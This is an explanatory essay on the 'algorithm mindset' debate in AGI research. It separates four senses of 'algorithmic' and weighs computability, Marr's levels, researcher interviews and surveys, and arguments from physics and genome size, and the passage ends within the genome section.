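# The "Algorithm Mindset" in AGI Research and Whether Human Intelligence Is Algorithmic

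## What "algorithmic" means and what the two sides claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about how anyone might build one. Part of the disagreement is about whether human intelligence is algorithmic, meaning that the brain works by a procedure a machine could follow. Some critics say that researchers trained in computer science have an "algorithm mindset" and expect AGI to arrive when somebody finds the right algorithm. These critics think this misunderstands the brain, because the cortex, its folded outer layer, is too complicated or too unlike a program for anyone to capture it in an algorithm. Others answer that the brain clearly does run an algorithm, perhaps a short one.

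In much of this debate, people use "algorithmic" to mean different things. The word covers at least four separate claims, and someone can accept one and reject another without contradiction. Distinguishing them requires a few terms from logic and computer science, where they have more exact meanings than in ordinary speech.

### Algorithms and their limits

An algorithm is a finite, exact procedure that a machine can carry out step by step. Logicians had a version of the idea, called an "effective method", before electronic computers existed. *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four conditions for such a method. It must consist of a finite number of exact instructions, and following them without error must produce the result in a finite number of steps. A person must be able to follow them with only paper and pencil, and must need no insight or ingenuity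 to do so. Column addition, as schools teach it, meets all four conditions.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing replaced this informal notion with an exact one. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of instructions. To add 2 and 3, the machine starts with a tape that holds two strokes, a blank square, and three more strokes. The head fills the blank with a stroke, moves to the end of the row, and erases the last stroke, which leaves five. Turing also showed that one "universal" machine can do what any other Turing machine does if it receives that machine's table as input. Ordinary digital computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is limited.

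A task is computable if some Turing machine could carry it out, given enough time and memory. The digits of π are computable even though they never end, because a machine can print as many of them as we want. The halting function specifies, for every Turing machine, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. It is uncomputable because no Turing machine can produce all those answers. *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), in the same encyclopedia, notes that most functions are uncomputable, since there are vastly more functions than machines.

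Tractable is a stricter term, for problems that a machine can solve with time and resources that grow manageably with the size of the problem. Adding two numbers of n digits takes about n steps. A truth table, the standard way to check whether a logical formula is true whatever the facts, is also an algorithm, but it is useless for large formulas because it needs one row for every combination of true and false. A formula with n simple statements needs 2ⁿ rows. Three statements need 8 rows, and seventy need about 1.2 × 10²¹, which is more than the number of milliseconds since the beginning of the universe, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts at about 4.5 × 10²⁰.

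The study of the resources that computations need is called complexity theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, some writers also use that name for the study of chaotic physical systems, so a critic who calls the cortex "too complex" may mean it in either sense.

Intractability constrains theories of the brain. If a task needs exponentially many steps, no brain solves every case of it exactly, and people who cope with such tasks must be using shortcuts that work over a limited range. But the hardness results mostly concern the worst case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses Tetris as an example. Mathematicians have proved that certain questions about the game are hard in the worst case, but the proof does not establish how hard it is to play well with the blocks that players actually meet. Such results narrow down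 which program a brain could be running, but they do not show that it runs no program.

### One sum on two machines

The neuroscientist David Marr, in his 1982 book *Vision*, separated three levels at which one can explain anything that processes information. The computational level covers what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, including how the system represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level covers the physical stuff that carries the procedure out. (Marr's "computational" has little to do with "computable"; it is closer to "the job".)

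To add 3 and 1 in binary, we write them as 11 and 01 and work from right to left. In the right column, 1 and 1 make 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 1, 0 and the carried 1 also make 10, so we again write 0 and carry 1. The result is 100, which is 4.

A marble adder can do this with wooden rockers, each of which tips one way for 0 and the other way for 1. A marble that lands on a rocker at 1 tips it back to 0 and sends a marble, the carry, to the next rocker on the left. An electronic calculator uses much the same procedure of binary digits and carries, but with transistors that switch voltages. An abacus, which UMass Boston (2020) compares with the calculator in a teaching example, does the same job by a different procedure, since its beads stand for decimal places. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this multiple realizability, which means that different procedures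 can do the same job and different kinds of hardware can carry out the same procedure.

The marble adder also answers the popular objection that the brain cannot be a computer because nobody can point to its software. *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that nobody can point to the software of a mechanical adder either. The adder's procedure is built into its construction, with no program in memory, just as the gears of some watches embody the rules for month lengths and leap years.

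Some philosophers of science think Marr's levels are harder to separate than this. These "mechanists" see the levels as different simplifications of a single mechanism and think a good explanation has to span them. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defend the three levels while accepting part of this objection. They argue that neural details constrain both the function and the algorithm, so the choice of hardware at the lowest level is not arbitrary.

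### Four questions in one word

With these terms in hand, the question "is human intelligence algorithmic?" splits into four:

1. Could any computer reproduce what the brain does?
2. Could people find such a program with feasible effort?
3. Is there a short description that generates it?
4. Is a procedure the right level of description, or does the physics of cells matter?

Question 1 is only about possibility, so the program may be as long and as slow as you like. The LessWrong essay illustrates the claim with a thought experiment. About 0.2% of the neurons in the human central nervous system deal at least partly with physical input and output, such as detecting light or contracting muscles. The essay claims that if someone removed the other 99.8% and connected the remaining neurons by a science-fiction radio link to a fast enough computer with the right program, the person would be exactly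 as competent as before. The claim doesn't hold trivially for every organ, because nobody could do this to a spleen, whose work is physical and chemical. A commenter objected that engineers already build artificial hearts and dialysis machines. This is true but slightly beside the point, because those devices pump and filter, while the imagined computer only sends and receives signals.

The essay appeals in passing to the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. This is weaker support for a yes to question 1 than it may seem, because the thesis concerns what a person can do by rote with paper and pencil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a widespread mistake to think that Turing's results entail that a Turing machine can simulate the brain, and it treats as an open empirical question whether nature contains processes that no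 Turing machine can simulate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science states the thesis more broadly, so that it covers every physically possible system, which is the reading the Stanford entry rejects. *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (Piccinini, 2007) concludes that the thesis does not support the view that inner computations explain the mind, and treats that view as an empirical hypothesis. A yes to question 1 may well be right, but the support for it has to come from what physics and biology show about brains.

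Question 2 needs separate treatment because a program can exist even if we can't find it or run it in practice. Another commenter on the essay imagined a brain that exploits quantum effects, so that an ordinary computer would need 100,000 times the computation to match it. That brain would still pass the radio-link test, but knowing this would help an engineer very little. A program for general intelligence might also be very hard to find, even if it would be easy to recognise, just as a jigsaw may take weeks to put together although anyone can see at a glance whether it is complete.

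Question 3 is about length. The first trillion digits of π look patternless, yet a few lines of code can print them all. A record of a trillion coin tosses also looks patternless, but it almost certainly can't be described in a form much shorter than the record itself. A computer can store and reproduce either list. The question is whether human intelligence is more like the digits of π or the coin tosses. The word "generates" matters because the short description might be a recipe for growth or learning that looks nothing like the finished product.

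Question 4 is the most philosophical of the four and the easiest to confuse with question 1. A falling stone covers a distance proportional to the square of the time. Any computer can calculate that function, but it would be odd to say that the stone follows a procedure for squaring. The neuroscientist Romain Brette points out in *What is computational neuroscience?* that a function's being computable does not imply that whatever implements it runs an algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists model rivers and planetary systems on computers without supposing that rivers compute.

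On the simplest account of computation, a physical system computes if its successive states can be matched to the steps of a computation. This counts far too many things as computers. If the four temperatures a rock passes through as it warms in the sun are labelled 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock has "computed" what a logic gate does when it repeatedly flips its own output. Stricter accounts require the system's own causal make-up to produce each step, which rules out the rock because the sun causes its changes. Whether brains qualify under the stricter accounts is still in dispute. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues that computational models cannot be literally true of any real system, while Egan defends the opposing view in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*.

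In the comments on the LessWrong essay, a reader objected that an adder starts as someone's diagram of logic gates, whereas brains evolved without one. The author replied that nobody designed the eye either, yet it captures images by the principles found in a textbook on cameras. The author likewise expects the brain's principles to appear in some present or future algorithms textbook. The reader was not persuaded, and doubted that even enough study of a brain would yield a model that could stand in for it. The analogy shows that evolved things can obey engineering principles, but it cannot show that the principles of thinking separate cleanly from the tissue.

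### What a system learns, and the rule by which it learns

Question 3 has a further trap in it, and artificial neural networks are the best place to see it. A neural network is a web of simple units joined by connections, each with a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Nobody types in useful weights. The programmer writes a learning rule, a procedure by which the network changes its connections in response to experience, and the computer applies it over and over to examples. In its plainest form the rule is one line:

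new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.5, receives the input 2 and should output 3. It outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the error is the square of the difference between the actual and correct outputs, the error is 4 and its slope with respect to the weight is −8. With η at 0.1, the weight moves to 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and the next output is 2.6, which is closer to 3.

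A modest network for reading handwritten digits might take 784 pixels as input, pass them through 100 intermediate units and produce 10 outputs, one per digit. That makes 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 weights, and the code that trains them fits on a page. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, but a few hundred lines of code, using standard software libraries, can define a model of that type and its training loop. No one wrote the learned computation stored in the weights, which is what the network carries out after training.

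Such a network is algorithmic under question 1, because it consists of multiplication and addition and a computer already runs it. Under question 3, the answer depends on whether we are describing the learning rule, which is compact, or the learned computation, for which no one has found a compact description. The short training code doesn't count as a short description of the weights, because it produces them only in combination with an enormous amount of training data.

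Marr's algorithmic level can likewise describe either the training or the trained network. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers who apply his scheme to machine learning put the network's architecture and learning procedure at this level, which describes the training. An algorithmic account of how the trained network tells a 3 from an 8 would describe a different procedure, which someone would have to work out from the weights.

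Brains have both of these. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, change with experience according to rules that neuroscientists partly know, and an adult's command of French or chess is learned. Brains also have some circuits, especially for reflexes and drives, that are largely wired in by development. Two people arguing over "the brain's algorithm" may mean different things on this list, which could differ in size by many orders of magnitude.

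### The cortex

Most of the argument concerns the cortex, which is central to perception, planning and language. In humans it is a sheet of tissue a few millimetres thick, folded to fit inside the skull. Most of it, the neocortex, has six layers, which differ in their cell types and connections. Anatomists also divide the sheet into areas. One at the back of the head receives signals from the eyes, another near the top sends commands towards the muscles, and large regions elsewhere are less directly connected to either. Columns, which are narrow groups of cells that tend to respond to similar things, run through the layers at right angles to the surface, though neuroscientists dispute whether they are true working units. Jeff Hawkins, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, puts the neocortex at about 75% of the brain. That figure measures bulk, and most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum,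 a separate structure at the back that helps to tune movement. The cortex constantly exchanges signals with other structures, including the thalamus, which relays signals to it, the basal ganglia, which help to select actions, and the hippocampus, which it needs to form new memories of events.

### The two positions

Supporters of the compact-algorithm view believe that human intelligence comes mainly from a small number of learning procedures that people could write down. Their main claim is a yes to question 3, but only for the learning rule; they don't claim that everything an adult knows could be written down so briefly. Hawkins expresses a similar view when he describes the neocortex as running on a "very repetitive algorithm". His description relies on the hypothesis of cortical uniformity, which is that all areas of the cortex work in much the same way. Supporters assume that the answer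 to question 1 is yes, and on question 4 they hold that the procedure is what matters and that the cells are one way of carrying it out.

Its supporters usually also give an optimistic answer to question 2, because they think short programs are easier to find. That needs a separate argument, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of just a thousand bits. Even a short program can be very hard to find unless something, such as evidence from the brain, guides the search.

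Some people who say that the brain runs an algorithm don't hold this view. The LessWrong essay calls the brain's algorithm "extraordinarily complex" and doesn't claim that it is short. The essay answers yes to questions 1 and 4, and its author is hopeful about question 2.

People who hold the non-algorithmic view disagree with one another about as much as with the other side. The boldest answer no to question 1, claiming that human thought does something no Turing machine can do. The best-known argument for this rests on Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof. Others set question 1 aside and answer no to question 4. They think a computer might imitate a brain as it might imitate a storm, but that "algorithm" is the wrong description of what living tissue does, and that anyone who tries to extract the procedure and discard the biology will lose something that contributes to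 how the brain works. The complaint about the cortex's complexity comes mostly from a third group, who can accept that a computer could in principle do what the brain does. They answer no to question 3, so they expect the effort in question 2 to be hopeless or at least very long.

Another rejection sounds like one of these but is much milder. Many neuroscientists dismiss the idea that the brain is a computer, but Marcus (2015), in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, observes that they often mean a serial machine that loads a program into memory and runs it one instruction at a time. The brain is almost certainly not such a machine, but it could still be algorithmic, since a marble adder is not one either and still adds by following a procedure.

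A critic who says that the cortex is too complex to be an algorithm is usually making a claim about questions 2 and 3, while a defender who replies that the brain obviously runs one is answering question 1. Both can be right, because a large enough computer might be able to do everything a brain does by running a program so long and irregular that no team of people would ever write it. The critic still has to show that the program is like that, and that a learning rule could not produce it. The defender has to give some reason to believe that the rule is short, or that people can find it.

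## Interviews and surveys of researchers

"Algorithm mindset" is an informal phrase with no recognised author, and people who use it rarely spell out the reasoning behind it. As an argument, the charge goes roughly like this:

1. Training in computer science rewards people for finding exact procedures.
2. People with that training therefore come to expect that intelligence is an exact procedure too, and one that somebody could write down.
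3. This expectation decides which route to AGI they take and how soon they think it will arrive.
4. The expectation is wrong, so their route and their dates are wrong as well.

Almost any undergraduate computer science syllabus supports the claim about what the training rewards. It is much harder to show that the training leads people to expect a short algorithm for intelligence. That would require comparing people from different fields, preferably before and after their training, because students who already think in procedures may be the ones who choose computer science. To show that this expectation shapes views of how and when AGI will arrive, a critic would need to find that people who believe in a short algorithm are more likely to expect AGI soon. Information about researchers cannot settle whether the expectation is wrong, because that depends on facts about brains and machines.

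Interviews and surveys can therefore provide evidence about only the two middle claims. That evidence is loosely relevant, because the interviewers were mostly studying other questions.

### How training shapes expectations

Richard Ngo, a computer scientist, gives a first-hand account of the effect in *How hard is implementing intelligence?* (2018), where he compares his instincts with those of a mathematician friend, Alex. The two had very different views on how surprising it would be if nobody built a human-like intelligence in the next 200 years. Alex is used to problems like Fermat's last theorem, which takes one line to state but took more than 350 years to prove, and to proofs that one small error can invalidate.

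Ngo's instinct is that once people have worked out what abilities like abstraction involve, writing a program that has them should be relatively easy. His reason is that computer science is less than a century old and its theory is unusually tidy. A Turing machine with several tapes can compute exactly what a machine with one tape can. A solution to one problem often converts easily into a solution to others, and an approximation is often good enough when an exact answer is out of reach.

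That is very close to the expectation the critics describe, and Ngo calls both his own perspective and his friend's "quite biased". The easy problems in mathematics are gone because the field is so old, and computer science is so young that it has solved few hard ones. But he doesn't think the difference is all bias. A proof is either valid or not, but people can improve a machine-learning method in tiny steps by trial and error. The messiness that allows this also makes a clean conceptual advance harder. Ngo says he isn't sure how these two properties should affect expectations about AGI.

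Ngo's training as a computer scientist did not lead him to predict early dates for AGI. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, another 20% in the 20 years after that, and another 20% in the following 20, so his median was about 60 years away, in the late 2070s. He left 10% for more than 150 years or never.

Other computer scientists, such as Peter Kassan, don't share the expectation. In a 2006 article in the magazine *Skeptic*, Kassan attacked the pursuit of human-level AI, starting with the company that Jeff Hawkins had founded in 2005 to build intelligent machines on principles from neuroscience. He argued that the way people reason "can't be reduced to an algorithmic procedure like arithmetic or formal logic". He cited studies in which only beginners followed explicit rules, while experts responded to patterns and didn't notice that they were making decisions.

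His other evidence came from language. In an example he borrowed from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, a committee denies a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence" or "because they feared violence". The verb determines whether "they" means the group or the committee, and a reader needs knowledge of the world to tell which.

Kassan uses "algorithmic" in a narrow sense. He criticizes the attempt to write human knowledge down as explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and his examples do count against that. They don't rule out a procedure behind an expert's judgement, because people can't observe most of what their own brains do. A chess master who sees the right move couldn't explain it even if an algorithm had produced it. Language models now handle most sentences of Winograd's kind entirely by arithmetic, though nobody wrote the rules they use.

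Kassan also argued from the brain's size. He put the human cortex at 30 billion neurons and a thousand trillion synapses. At one line of code per synapse, a program to simulate it would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, which he put at 40 million lines, and at usual software error rates it would contain about 20 trillion mistakes. He conceded in passing that the program itself might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data, but he called the distinction unimportant. It is crucial to the compact-algorithm view. Kassan's calculation would be a serious objection if people had to write each synapse by hand, but supporters of that view expect a learning rule to set the synapses, as one set GPT-3's weights.

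### Neuroscientists who look for algorithms

The expectation is also common among neuroscientists. Tim Behrens, Konrad Kording, Peter Dayan and Randall O'Reilly all think about the brain in terms of algorithms. Dayan's doctorate was in artificial intelligence, which a defender of the charge could cite, but O'Reilly's was in psychology.

A speaker in Stanford's *What is Computation's Role in Neuroscience?* described an "intellectual angst" among neuroscientists about artificial networks that recognise faces. Researchers know every connection in such a network and can measure every signal, but they can't state the "algorithmic principles" by which it recognises a face in an array of pixels. They do understand the learning algorithm, and the speaker conceded that the explanation may never go deeper than that. Neuroscientists who feel this angst also want an algorithmic account of the computation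 the network has learned.

Blake Richards is hard to place on either side. He works on both neuroscience and AI at McGill University and the research institute Mila. Part of his research is a search for the brain's learning algorithm. It concerns how the cortex might achieve something like backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight in an artificial network contributed to an error. Richards also accepts that a machine could do anything a human brain can. Yet he dislikes the notion of AGI because he thinks ability is specialised, so that being good at folding proteins, for example, is no help in directing traffic.

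Richards's opponents answer that working out what kind of system would solve a problem, and then building it, is a more general skill. Someone who has it could work on proteins and then move on to traffic. Because both sides agree that the brain runs algorithms and that machines could match it, an algorithm mindset can't explain their disagreement, which is about what "general" means.

The charge may have suited an earlier generation of AI better. In an interview with AIhub, a news site about AI research, one researcher recalled that AI and neuroscience had little to say to each other when AI consisted of symbols, rules and logic. AI researchers would ask neuroscientists where the symbols were, and the neuroscientists would ask how to find them. The researcher still describes AI engineers as people "who don't know biology", but says that the two groups now talk because units, weights and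 attention make sense to both. A neural network depends much less on somebody finding the right procedure than an AI made of hand-written rules did, since people write only the part that learns.

### What sceptics and optimists gave as their reasons

In 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed AI researchers about the risks of current and future systems, and described the work in a public talk (Gates, 2022). One transcript, *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, records a conversation with an unnamed computational neuroscientist. If people who know the brain commonly accuse AGI research of an "algorithm mindset", one might expect the charge to come up in an interview like this.

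The neuroscientist was sceptical, saying that general AI was "50 plus years" away. When Gates asked whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand, the neuroscientist answered, "I don't know". Progress looked exponential at the time, the neuroscientist said, but so does the start of any curve that later flattens out. Every advance had taken many separate steps, and progress might stall at any of the steps still to come. The neuroscientist also expected that a general intelligence would need a body, would have to learn and perceive at the same time, and might need new hardware with circuits that behave a little like neurons.

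The neuroscientist blamed money and incentives, not the way computer scientists think. Companies profit from small gains over their competitors, and most papers at the big conferences show that a new method beats its rivals but don't examine what the trained network is doing. One result is that networks fail in unexpected ways. An adversarial example, for instance, is an image with a slight alteration that would not fool a person but makes the network give a bizarre answer. The neuroscientist thought that researchers who don't understand their systems will get badly stuck when they reach the systems' limits.

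Critics of the algorithm mindset accuse researchers of looking too hard for the right procedure, but this neuroscientist made nearly the opposite charge, that they didn't care enough what the procedure was. The neuroscientist also conceded that DeepMind and OpenAI had produced extremely impressive results, and admitted that not wanting to do that kind of work was "maybe biasing my response". The interview took place eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its examples of what networks couldn't do describe earlier systems.

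An older set of interviews is less informative on this point. Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed a list of questions to people he regarded as experts. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, an index by Gyrodiot (2020), lists AI researchers such as Shane Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber, along with the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman. Kruel asked when AI would match people at science and engineering, whether it might then rapidly improve itself, and how dangerous that would be. He didn't ask the experts what kind of thing intelligence is or why they held their views.

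*Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* contains answers from three people who worked on AI. Pei Wang and J. Storrs Hall both gave a 50% chance that AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming by 2030, then less than 20 years away. Paul Cohen, a professor at the University of Arizona, declined to give a date. He said sixty years of AI had shown that "generality is hard, specialization is easy", and he expected a few more decades of AI assistants that helped scientists with parts of their work.

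Wang's answers come closest to the compact-algorithm view. He expected a human-level system to follow roughly the same principles of information processing as a person, and he saw no evidence that any later system could have substantially better principles. A critic could cite him as an example of the algorithm mindset, but would then have to explain why Cohen, who had spent his career in the same field, answered differently. Expecting AGI soon may be a cause of someone's choice of work as much as a result of it, since people who think AGI is close have more reason to choose work related to it. Wang was trying to build general-purpose AI, and Hall had written a book about its possibly imminent arrival.

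In the comments, Kruel himself saw no good reason to think that humans would "stumble upon simple algorithms" that could then improve themselves far beyond human ability. He called the idea "pure speculation", but added that he lacked the background to judge. He doubted whether such algorithms exist and whether people could find them, and offered no theory about why others believed in them.

### Surveys about scaling

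Surveys reach more people than interviews but allow much shorter answers. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published AAAI (2025), a long report on the future of the field with a chapter on AGI. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), 24 experienced researchers worked on the AAAI report from the summer of 2024 under the society's president, Francesca Rossi, and collected views from the wider community.

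*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* summarises a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The question covered current approaches in general, not only language models. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. The Decoder adds that 53% were in North America.

This result is at least a sign that many researchers disagree with the view that more computing power is enough, and people sometimes take it as a defeat for the optimists. It is much harder to interpret for the algorithm mindset. Someone who thinks AGI needs a brilliant new algorithm would answer "unlikely" because scaling current approaches won't supply one, but so would someone who thinks intelligence isn't algorithmic at all. The 76% who chose that answer would therefore include both groups, even though they disagree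 about nearly everything in this debate.

The panel's account of what current systems lack can also be read in two ways. The Decoder's summary mentions long-term planning, continuous learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. A computer scientist could see these as algorithms still to be found, while a critic could see them as features of a living animal and conclude that the researchers have been building the wrong kind of thing.

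The respondents who expected scaling to work don't fit the charge very well either, since they rely mainly on computing power and data and expect the procedure to stay much as it is. The same outlook appears in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 AI safety specialists. Many of them expected the first human-level AI to be developed from today's language models, probably larger, with some tweaks and extra software to help it act. The interviewer warns that the 17 are not necessarily representative. Still, if many people who expect AGI from current methods think the main algorithm is already here, they are not well described as "waiting for somebody to find the right algorithm".

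The AAAI figure needs some caution too. A random sample of 475 people would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, but people chose whether to answer this survey, and nobody can calculate the error this introduces. The question also asked about "current approaches", which meant those of 2024 and early 2025. Two thirds of the respondents worked in universities. This may have influenced their answers, because most universities can't afford to train the largest models, which gives people who work there a reason to hope that scale isn't the answer.

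A proper test of the "algorithm mindset" charge would group respondents by field of study rather than by employer, since universities employ both computer scientists and neuroscientists. Both groups would answer the same question, plus a separate one about whether what AGI still lacks is a procedure that people could write down.

### Why the source of a belief doesn't settle its truth

Suppose this test supported the critics by showing that computer scientists believe in a short algorithm far more often than neuroscientists do, and that training causes the difference. The belief might still be true. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to conclude that a belief is false because of how someone came to hold it.

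Such a finding would weaken the belief's support in one respect, because it would make the computer scientists' opinion worth less as evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much less:

odds after hearing the opinion = odds before × (chance they would say it if true ÷ chance they would say it if false)

An outsider might give the compact-algorithm view a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3. If computer scientists would endorse the view 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, their endorsement multiplies the odds by 4, and the outsider should move to about 73%. If their training raises the second figure to 60%, the outsider should move only to about 47%. If they would endorse the view 80% of the time whether or not it is true, their endorsement is no evidence and the outsider should stay at 40%. Their endorsement should lower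 the outsider's estimate only if they were more likely to endorse the view when it was false, and critics of the algorithm mindset don't claim that.

The formula applies to opinions, not to arguments. Ngo, for instance, also argues that brains keep working despite knocks, noisy chemistry and damage, so the algorithms behind intelligence probably don't need fine adjustment. Testing that argument requires evidence about brains, and his field of study is irrelevant.

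This kind of explanation also applies to biologists, who spend their careers on exceptions and fine detail, which could make any short account of the brain look naive to them. If training discredits the computer scientist's optimism, it should discredit the biologist's pessimism equally. But training also teaches people things. A programmer who has watched a page of code train a network has learned something about how much complicated behaviour a short program can produce, and an anatomist who has spent ten years on one type of synapse knows something about how much such a program might leave out. Nobody can tell how biased either of them is without independent evidence about how the cortex works.

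## Arguments from physics, the genome and evolution

Three arguments that human intelligence is algorithmic rely on evidence anyone can check: the laws of physics, the size of the human genome, and how quickly evolution produced humans. Supporters often combine them into a single case for a simple brain algorithm, although they concern different questions.

### Physics and simulation

The premises of the argument from physics are that brains obey the same laws as everything else and that a computer can work out what those laws imply. If both are true, some program can reproduce what a brain does, so the answer to question 1, whether any computer could do it, is yes.

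Steven Byrnes defends the first premise in his LessWrong essay *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*. He says that scientists have been measuring neurons and synapses for a very long time, and that everything they have found fits ordinary physics and chemistry. Physicists can't yet fully combine quantum mechanics with gravity, but the gaps in their theory concern things like the Big Bang and microscopic black holes. Byrnes expects that filling them will reveal nothing new about brains.

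The physicist David Deutsch supplied the second premise in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985). He proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any physical system on which people could experiment. By "perfectly" he means that, with the right program, no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the computer from the system. This goes well beyond the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns a person with paper and pencil. Deutsch regards it as an empirical principle with the same standing as the conservation of energy. He points out that even calculators work only because the laws of physics happen to permit machines that add.

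A Turing machine can't meet this standard in a world of classical physics. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a classical system has more possible states than a Turing machine has finite inputs. Deutsch's universal computer is therefore a quantum one. A Turing machine can compute every function of whole numbers that this computer can, but it is slower at some tasks.

Deutsch applied the principle to AGI in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form. He wrote that AGI "must be possible" because some program on a general-purpose computer could emulate anything that physical objects do, in as much detail as we like, given enough time and memory. He adds, in a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, that he proved this in the 1980s. That seems too strong, because in his 1985 paper he claimed that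 the principle is consistent with what physicists then knew about nature. In *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, the computer scientist Michael Nielsen (2015) wrote that nobody had yet deduced the principle from the laws of physics, partly because nobody knows all of them. He also thought that the principle probably holds only for very close approximation, not perfect simulation.

An approximation should be enough to simulate a brain. Suppose a neuron's voltage is 10 millivolts above its resting level and falls back at a rate of one twentieth of the remaining excess per millisecond. A program that advances in steps of one millisecond puts the excess at 9.5 millivolts after the first step, while the exact answer is 9.512. With steps a tenth as long, the program gets 9.511. As the steps get shorter, the error soon becomes smaller than the random fluctuations in a real neuron. Small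 errors can grow, so a simulated brain would eventually have different thoughts from the original. But noise would also cause two identical living brains to have different thoughts, without making either less intelligent.

Randomness is a problem for the strictest version of the argument. Piccinini notes that a Turing machine cannot produce a genuinely random process, so any such process in nature refutes the claim that everything physical is Turing-computable. Byrnes replies that algorithms are allowed to use randomness. For instance, Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method, estimates quantities by random sampling. Engineers can also connect a computer to a source of physical noise, so the objection matters much more in logic than in building a mind.

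Another common objection is that people always compare the brain to the latest technology, such as hydraulic systems, telegraph networks and telephone exchanges, and that the computer may be one more passing metaphor. Byrnes answers that all of these are machines that can run algorithms, so the comparisons were attempts to express the same correct idea. One of his readers added that nobody compared the brain to an aeroplane when aeroplanes were the newest technology.

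### How much the argument from physics proves

Piccinini calls the argument from physics a "Pyrrhic victory" for people who think computation explains the mind. If the argument works because brains are physical, it works equally well for every other physical system, so it can't explain what is special about thinking.

Some of the best-known opponents of the computer model of the mind accept that a computer can simulate the brain's operations. Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, thinks this is obvious, in the same sense in which a computer can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He still denies that the brain is a digital computer, because he thinks nothing is a symbol, or a 0 or a 1, until an observer interprets it that way. In his view, then, no fact about neurons could make them a computer. He is answering question 4, whether a procedure is the right level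 of description, and the physics does not bear on that.

Readers of Byrnes's essay made a similar complaint. One said that it never defined "algorithm" and guessed that the word meant anything entirely concerned with processing information. The reader gave the example of a knotted wire whose surface repels itself. The wire will work its way loose, and its movements amount to a solution to the untangling problem, but it isn't clear whether it has run an algorithm or simply come undone. The reader also thought that the claim was just Turing's thesis applied to brains. Byrnes replied, "Something like that", and added that people who found it obvious were not his audience. The reader then called the essay mostly an attack on a straw man, because most people who dislike the word "algorithm" take it to mean that the brain computes in much the way a computer does, which Byrnes doesn't claim.

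This objection seems right about most critics of the algorithm mindset, whose complaint is about the cortex's complexity. But Byrnes's contrast between the brain and the spleen showed that his claim isn't empty.

Other writers use "computation" in an even broader sense, which covers organs such as the spleen as well as the brain. In *AI Is Evolving*, the Google executives Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe computing as a natural phenomenon that existed long before computers. They argue that living things must compute to grow, heal and reproduce, and that DNA is code, although cells don't execute it in sequence.

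They report an experiment in which Google researchers filled a simulated "soup" with random strings of 64 bytes. Eight of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in a tiny programming language. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them, ran the result as a program and separated them again. After a few million interactions, strings that copied themselves appeared. The experiment is a good answer to the claim that the brain can't run an algorithm because nobody wrote one. It helps much less in identifying the brain's algorithm, and a definition that covers all living tissue can't show how the cortex differs from the liver.

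### The size of the genome

The argument from the genome concerns length, so it bears on question 3, whether a short description generates human intelligence. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, so each unit takes 2 bits to specify. The human genome has about 3 billion of these units, or base pairs, for a total of 6 billion bits (750 megabytes). A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Recording only whether each synapse is strong or weak would take one bit per synapse, or 12.5 terabytes in total, nearly 17,000 times as much as the genome can hold.

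Even that comparison understates the mismatch, because one bit doesn't specify which neurons a synapse connects. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, counts the bits needed to specify each connection's target neuron. Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of all the connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck".

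The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list all the connections between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table with a yes or no for every possible pair needs only about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. A mammal's genome is too small for such a table, so it has to contain rules for growing connections instead. A rule can be much shorter than its result. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size.

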